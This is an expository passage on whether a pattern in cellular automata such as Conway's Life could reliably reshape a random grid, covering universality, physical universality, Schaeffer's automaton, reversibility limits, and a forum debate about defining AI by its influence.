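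Itaibn disagreed, arguing that a random grid settles into much the same ash everywhere, so any method that can clear it should work across the whole grid. Finding the method might take great intelligence, but the designer could do that beforehand and build the method into the starting pattern. The pattern would only have to follow a fixed routine and keep track of its position. Callahan's sweep, a small example, changes every part of the band that needs changing without using sensors.

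Flint replied that matter in the physical universe is also spread roughly evenly, yet a small device would seem to need something like intelligence to rearrange it. Itaibn answered that the universe is uniform only on the largest scales. On smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is useful because it can deal with such different things. Settled ash has small objects and an even overall texture, with little structure at the scales in between.

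On this view, clearing ash would be weak evidence of agency, however large the area. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, suggested a harder test, in which the machine must reach its goal while learning the automaton's rule or detecting patterns in the starting cells. A fixed routine that could clear any amount of ordinary ash could still fail this test, because its designer would not know which patterns to prepare it for. The machine would have to find those patterns using probes that alter whatever they touch.

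## Which properties would guarantee more than universality does?

Universality guarantees that a program can run on an otherwise empty grid. The table compares it with three properties that don't assume the rest of the grid is empty. For each property, a designer is given a task and sets some of the cells. The design must then accomplish the task for all or most possible states of the remaining cells.

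| Property | Task | Designer chooses | Has to work for | Does Life have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| universality | any program and input | a finite pattern | empty surroundings | yes |
| survival | any program and input | a finite pattern | most surroundings | nobody knows |
| control | a simple picture covering the grid | one corner of the grid | most contents of the rest | nobody knows |
| physical universality | any transformation of any finite region | everything outside the region, and how long to wait | every content of the region | no |

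Let W(*p*, *s*, *M*) mean that pattern *p* carries out program *M* in surroundings *s*, and write 0 for empty surroundings. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", the first two rows become

$$\forall M\ \exists p:\ W(p, 0, M) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall M\ \exists p\ \text{ for most } s:\ W(p, s, M)$$

Empty surroundings are only one of the possible values of *s*, and if a coin toss sets every outside cell, they practically never occur.

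The order of "for every" and "there is" also matters. For every path a glider might take towards a machine, there is a place where an eater would stop it. It doesn't follow that there is one pattern that stops a glider on every path, and nobody has found one.

### Universality without survival or control

Adding a third state, fire, to Life shows that universality does not imply survival. A burning cell burns forever and ignites its eight neighbours in the next generation, so a single fire eventually reaches every cell. Cells otherwise follow Life's rule. If no cell burns at the start, none ever will, so every computer and metapixel works as before and the new automaton is universal in both senses.

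If a machine 1,000 cells square sits on a grid where each outside cell starts dead, live or burning with equal probability, it touches 4,004 outside cells, and the chance that none of them is burning is about 1 in 10^705. The fire crosses the machine at one cell per generation, so nothing is left after 1,000 generations. A larger machine lasts longer only in proportion to its width. Machines in Life may last longer because Life has no fire, but universality cannot explain any such advantage.

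Janzing and Wocjan (2018), in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, made a change with the opposite effect. They added a third cell state, the brick, which never changes and which neighbouring cells count as dead. A closed ring of bricks protects a blinker forever, whatever lies outside, and would also protect any Life computer that needs only a fixed amount of space. But the computer could not sense or change anything beyond the bricks. If a third of the outside cells started as bricks, no pattern could turn the grid into a chosen picture, because nothing can remove a brick.

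Janzing and Wocjan also point out that running a finite pattern can take infinite resources, because it requires making sure that every cell outside the pattern is dead. They count a machine's resources as finite only if it works when all but finitely many cells are in an unknown state. By this standard, even a blinker may need infinite resources to run forever in Life, since something in the unknown region might eventually hit it.

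A machine needs only finite resources to last for a limited time, because nothing travels faster than one cell per generation. Rendell's first Turing machine takes 165,600 generations to double the number on its tape, so a surrounding margin of dead cells 165,600 wide prevents anything outside from affecting its answer. The machine and its margin together cover about 41,000 times the area of the machine alone. The same method gives, for any number of generations, a pattern that lasts that long in any surroundings, but it does not give a single pattern that lasts forever in any surroundings. The margin also prevents the machine from getting any information about its surroundings during that time.

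### Physical universality

A property that guaranteed sensing and acting would have to include the connection between a machine and the cells it works on. Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, proposed one such property and asked whether any automaton has it. An automaton has the property if every possible operation on a region can be carried out by setting the region's surroundings correctly and waiting. Janzing had in mind an experiment in which a computer fires laser pulses at a few ions to change their state. The computer, its software and the laser are all physical systems, so he treated the entire apparatus as one state of the ions' surroundings.

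Janzing considered three definitions:

1. For every starting content and every final content of a region, there are surroundings that turn one into the other.
2. For every final content, there are surroundings that produce it from any starting content.
3. For every transformation, there are surroundings that carry it out on any starting content.

The first lets the designer look at the region before setting the surroundings. Janzing preferred to include this inspection in the process, since it also has to happen inside the world. The second is too easy to satisfy. In an automaton where every cell copies its left-hand neighbour, the designer can place the desired content further to the left and wait for it to arrive. But the region's old content moves away to the right, and nothing can be computed from it.

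The third definition is physical universality. Janzing and Wocjan use an equivalent version due to Luke Schaeffer, in which the result may appear in a different region:

$$\forall X, Y, f\ \ \exists \varphi, t\ \ \forall x:\quad \alpha^{t}(\varphi \oplus x)\big|_{Y} = f(x)$$

Here *X* is the region where the content *x* starts, *Y* is the region where the result has to appear, and *f* is the transformation. φ is the surroundings, and φ ⊕ *x* is the complete grid. After *t* steps of the automaton α, the cells in *Y* must contain *f*(*x*). The designer fixes φ before knowing *x*, so any machine in the surroundings has to read *X* and act on what it finds.

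In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Aaronson argues that mere universality allows a world of "ivory-tower, eggheaded nerds" who could search for counterexamples to a famous conjecture about prime numbers but couldn't shelter from a hail of 1s, or even find out whether there was one. Physical universality addresses this problem. He gives the example of a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells in which a machine outside has to change every 0 to a 1 and every 1 to a 0.

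### Why Life is not physically universal

Life fails the definition because it can erase information before any machine has time to read it. Compare a full square of 25 live cells with the same square after someone has removed its centre cell:

```
OOOOO    OOOOO
OOOOO    OOOOO
OOOOO    OO.OO
OOOOO    OOOOO
OOOOO    OOOOO
```

In one generation, the centre cell can affect only itself and its eight neighbours. In the full square, each of these nine cells has eight live neighbours, so all nine die. In the other square, the centre cell is dead and has eight live neighbours, so it stays dead. The eight cells around it have seven live neighbours each, so they die too. Every other cell on the grid has the same neighbours in both cases, so the two grids are identical from generation 1 onwards, whatever surrounds the square.

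One transformation swaps these two squares and leaves all other contents unchanged. The swap has not happened in generation 0, because nothing has changed yet. In every later generation, both squares have led to the same result, but the transformation requires two different results. Life therefore cannot carry it out, whatever the surroundings and however long we wait, so Life is not physically universal.

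Aaronson gives the example of a single live cell in a large dead area, which vanishes without a trace. On a grid where a coin toss sets each cell live or dead, one or the other of the two squares above appears at about one place in 17 million, and no pattern in Life can ever determine which of the two was there.

This limits an agent less than it seems to. The two squares have the same future, so no goal about later generations can depend on the difference between them. An agent that cannot recover the past may still be able to control what happens next.

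An automaton has to be reversible to be physically universal, but reversibility is not enough. Norman Margolus's billiard-ball automaton is reversible and can compute, but patterns in it can form impenetrable walls. If a region contains a box sealed by such walls, no machine outside can detect whether a particle is bouncing around in the box.

### How Schaeffer's automaton works

Schaeffer, then a doctoral student in Aaronson's group, built the first physically universal automaton in 2014. Its rule divides the grid into two-by-two blocks of cells and updates each block as a unit. The block boundaries shift diagonally by one cell between updates. A particle alone in its block jumps to the opposite corner, for example from the upper left to the lower right. The shift then places it at the upper left of a new block, so it keeps moving in the same direction. The number of particles never changes,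 and anything more complicated happens only when three of them share a block.

Schaeffer proved that particles always disperse. If a square is *s* cells wide and everything outside it is empty, the square is empty after *s* steps. The particles end up in four clouds that move away from each other along the diagonals forever. Because the rule is reversible, the clouds still contain all the information about the square's original contents.

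A machine outside the square can therefore wait for the content to come out. To exchange the 0s and 1s in Aaronson's example, it would work as follows:

1. Particles that the designer has placed outside the square intercept the four clouds.
2. Further collisions decode the clouds into a sequence of bits, one for each original cell.
3. A circuit made of particle collisions inverts every bit. For another task, the designer would use another circuit.
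4. The machine converts the output into new clouds, which converge on the square and form the desired content at a time calculated in advance.

Schaeffer ran the construction in Golly. The result doesn't last, because the particles keep moving and the square empties again. The machine also disperses into clouds. Aaronson noted in the discussion below his post that a larger machine could collect these clouds and rebuild the first machine, and that a still larger one could rebuild the second.

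The dispersal also means that no finite set of particles can compute forever. A finite pattern can evaluate any fixed logic circuit but cannot be a universal computer. Life has universal computers but is not physically universal, so neither kind of universality implies the other.

Ville Salo and Ilkka Törmä built a one-dimensional version in *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (2015). Its particles move left or right at one or two cells per step. According to Janzing and Wocjan, everything in an otherwise empty stretch of the row leaves within a time proportional to the stretch's length, so a machine outside can again catch what comes out. In *A Physically Universal Quantum Cellular Automaton* (2015), Schaeffer extended the idea to quantum automata.

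### What physical universality leaves out

In these constructions, physical universality lets the designer set every cell outside the region for one particular task, so the unknown part is small and the machine surrounds it. An agent in uncontrolled surroundings is itself the small part, and its designer cannot set the cells around it.

The designer also has to place the cells exactly. Janzing (2018), in *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*, showed that an operation on an exact cell cannot be produced by specifying the surroundings only roughly, by the proportion of cells in each state in several large areas. Suppose all surroundings with roughly the right proportions invert one target cell and leave the cell to its right alone. Moving the surroundings one cell to the right hardly changes the proportions, so the shifted surroundings should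 still invert the target cell. But the rule works the same way everywhere, so they invert the cell to its right instead.

Physical universality also rules out guaranteed survival. Janzing proves this by supposing that a finite machine keeps some region in a fixed state from generation *t*₀ onwards, whatever lies beyond the machine. A second patch, the same size and shape as the machine and region together, lies more than *t*₀ cells away. Physical universality implies that some surroundings make the two patches exchange their contents. The exchange takes at least *t*₀ generations, because nothing travels faster than one cell per generation. Afterwards the region contains whatever was in the distant patch, which could be anything, so the machine cannot guarantee the fixed state.

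Janzing and Wocjan add that in random surroundings, any finite pattern has some chance of turning into any other pattern of the same size. The chance may be tiny, so a pattern could still last a long time in most surroundings. But in Schaeffer's automaton, the designer has to set at least *n*/4 − 1 blocks to restore even a single bit *n* times, or 249,999 blocks for a million repetitions. In the version of Life with bricks, a small ring would protect the bit forever. Where a suitable machine can do anything to any region, that includes regions containing an agent.

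### The control question

Flint's control question comes closer to what an agent needs, because the designer first sets only 10^40 of the grid's 10^60 cells and the rest are left to chance. The grid then has 10^60 generations to come to resemble a smiley face, which is plenty of time, since a glider can cross it diagonally in 4 × 10^30.

The designer has only 2^(10^40) corners to choose from, but the whole grid has 2^(10^60) possible states, so for any given surroundings the designer cannot reach most of them. Some are Gardens of Eden, which no earlier state can produce. For these reasons Flint asks only for a rough likeness of a picture that can be described briefly. In an appendix he would also accept success in 1 per cent of surroundings instead of 99 per cent.

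Rival patterns that could defeat the design should be rare. Cunningham estimates that a given pattern should appear by chance on a grid of this size only if it has at most about 199 cells, roughly a 14 by 14 box.

Flint hypothesized that arranging a large region into a chosen shape requires perception, cognition and action. The hypothesis does not cover cases like an exploding star, which affects a large region but cannot arrange it into a chosen shape. Flint suggested that if the hypothesis is true, people could define AI by its influence instead of its intelligence. Researchers usually measure intelligence by how an agent's actions depend on its observations, but a pattern in Life has no clearly marked channels for observation or action.

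One commenter, Lionel Levine, described a setting where control is possible without any of this. A program on a small part of a Turing machine's tape can draw a picture on the rest, whatever is there already. The head only has to keep count of its position and overwrite each square with the right symbol. For a tape of 10^30 squares, a counter of 100 binary digits is enough. However, the program relies on a head that no symbol can damage and a tape that contains no second head, whereas a machine in Life would have to protect itself.

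Itaibn, who had argued that the designer could work out a fixed routine beforehand, distinguished two kinds of intelligence. "Outer intelligence" is the ingenuity used to design an object, and "inner intelligence" is the object's own ability to deal with new situations. An engineer needs skill to build a rocket that hits a chosen target, but the rocket doesn't need that skill to fly. Flint had mentioned the difficulty of building a device to rearrange the cosmos, and itaibn thought this difficulty was a matter of outer intelligence only.

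Itaibn allowed that the corner would probably need some intelligence in one case, if intelligent patterns arose in the random part of the grid and it had to defeat them. Even then, it might win with strategies the designer had worked out beforehand. Flint, who wanted to define AI by influence, asked how anyone could call the loser more intelligent if the other side reliably won. By his definition, the winner is the better AI however it wins.

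Richard Ngo objected that the randomness that makes the picture hard to draw also makes an AI hard to keep running. A designer who could build a stable AI could probably also build a much simpler system that drew the picture. He added that trees and bacteria started small and reshaped the Earth, and asked whether they count as perceiving, thinking and acting. Flint replied that the difficulty of building an AI in Life comes from writing the software. Writing the software is also hard, but this does not answer Ngo's objection, because a machine that does not stay intact cannot run any software.

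Flint largely agreed about trees and bacteria. He saw no difference in kind between them, humans and future AIs, because all can start small and reshape large regions. Rocks, armchairs and microwave ovens cannot. Ngo replied that some of them are intelligent and some are not, and that Flint was using "AI" in a very unusual sense. Flint said he would call a robot an AI if it gathered resources and copied itself as well as a bacterium does. He had almost called his idea "the life hypothesis", but worried that "life-like" might be too vague or might just mean having a large effect.

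This concession weakens the hypothesis considerably. If bacteria count, an ash-clearing replicator with a fixed program probably would too, so its success would not be evidence against Flint. Under a narrower hypothesis, which counts only systems that form and test ideas about their surroundings, such a replicator would refute him. Nobody has built one that works in random surroundings, so the narrower hypothesis remains open.

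Mitchell Porter separated two questions that Flint had joined. An AI can exist wherever there are stable circuits, but to shape a random environment it also needs laws that allow observation and manipulation. In Life with bricks, for example, an AI with limited memory could run forever inside a ring without affecting anything outside. Flint accepted that Life might have some property that makes observation or manipulation impossible. He imagined that an agent could observe by sending out a fairly large structure that would return different gliders depending on what it hit. This would reveal only large-scale features and would change what it measured, but he thought measurement in the physical world has the same limits.

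Vanessa Kosoy suggested a harder test because Flint's designer already knows the rule and the statistics of the random cells, which leaves the machine very little to learn. She proposed choosing the starting cells by a method that favours patterns with short descriptions, much as AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs. The design would then have to succeed for most of the regularities that this method can produce, instead of just one kind of noise.

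### Control in a reversible world

Paul Christiano, another commenter, pointed out that physics is reversible, unlike Life, and that the control task must be impossible on average in a reversible world. Success requires an assumption about the surroundings, for example that they are sparse.

Suppose a reversible world has ten cells and the designer sets two. The other eight can start in 2^8 = 256 ways. A reversible rule never turns two different grids into the same one, so the 256 starting grids lead to 256 different final grids. If five grids count as the desired picture, the design succeeds from at most five of the 256 starting grids.

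For a reversible world with *N* cells, of which the designer sets *k*, the successful share is at most

$$\frac{S}{2^{\,N-k}}$$

where *S* is the number of grids that count as the picture. On a grid of Flint's size, if 1 per cent of the cells may be wrong, *S* is about 2^(0.08*N*). The share is then at most about 1 in 2^(0.92 × 10^60). No amount of intelligence in the corner can improve on this, because the limit applies to every possible corner.

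Sparse surroundings remove the obstacle. If only one outside cell in a billion starts live, there are about 2^(0.00000003*N*) typical surroundings, far fewer than the number of acceptable pictures. Counting then doesn't rule out a design that works for nearly all of these surroundings, but someone would still have to find one.

The limit does not apply to Life, because many different grids can turn into the same one. This erasure of information prevents Life from being physically universal, but it also leaves control of a random grid possible in principle.

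Christiano thought that a rule closer to physics would be better for studying the question, and Cunningham suggested Critters, a reversible automaton that Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus described in 1987. Like Schaeffer's automaton, it updates two-by-two blocks of cells and shifts the block boundaries at each step. A block with exactly two live cells doesn't change. In any other block, all four cells change state, and if three of them were live, the block also rotates by 180 degrees. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* later recommended reversible rules to AI safety researchers who had been using Life to study agents and optimisation.

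Critters is a reversible rule, so any finite grid running it eventually returns to its starting state, and a picture that appears there cannot last forever. Christiano asked why people talk so much more about Life, since Critters also supports universal computers. Cunningham answered that Life's rule is simpler and that a replicator in Critters would need a supply of food. Another commenter, Ben, explained that it needs food because a machine in a reversible world can only move disorder elsewhere, so it must have a region in a known state to move it into. That region serves as fuel, and the machine usually can't also draw its picture there.
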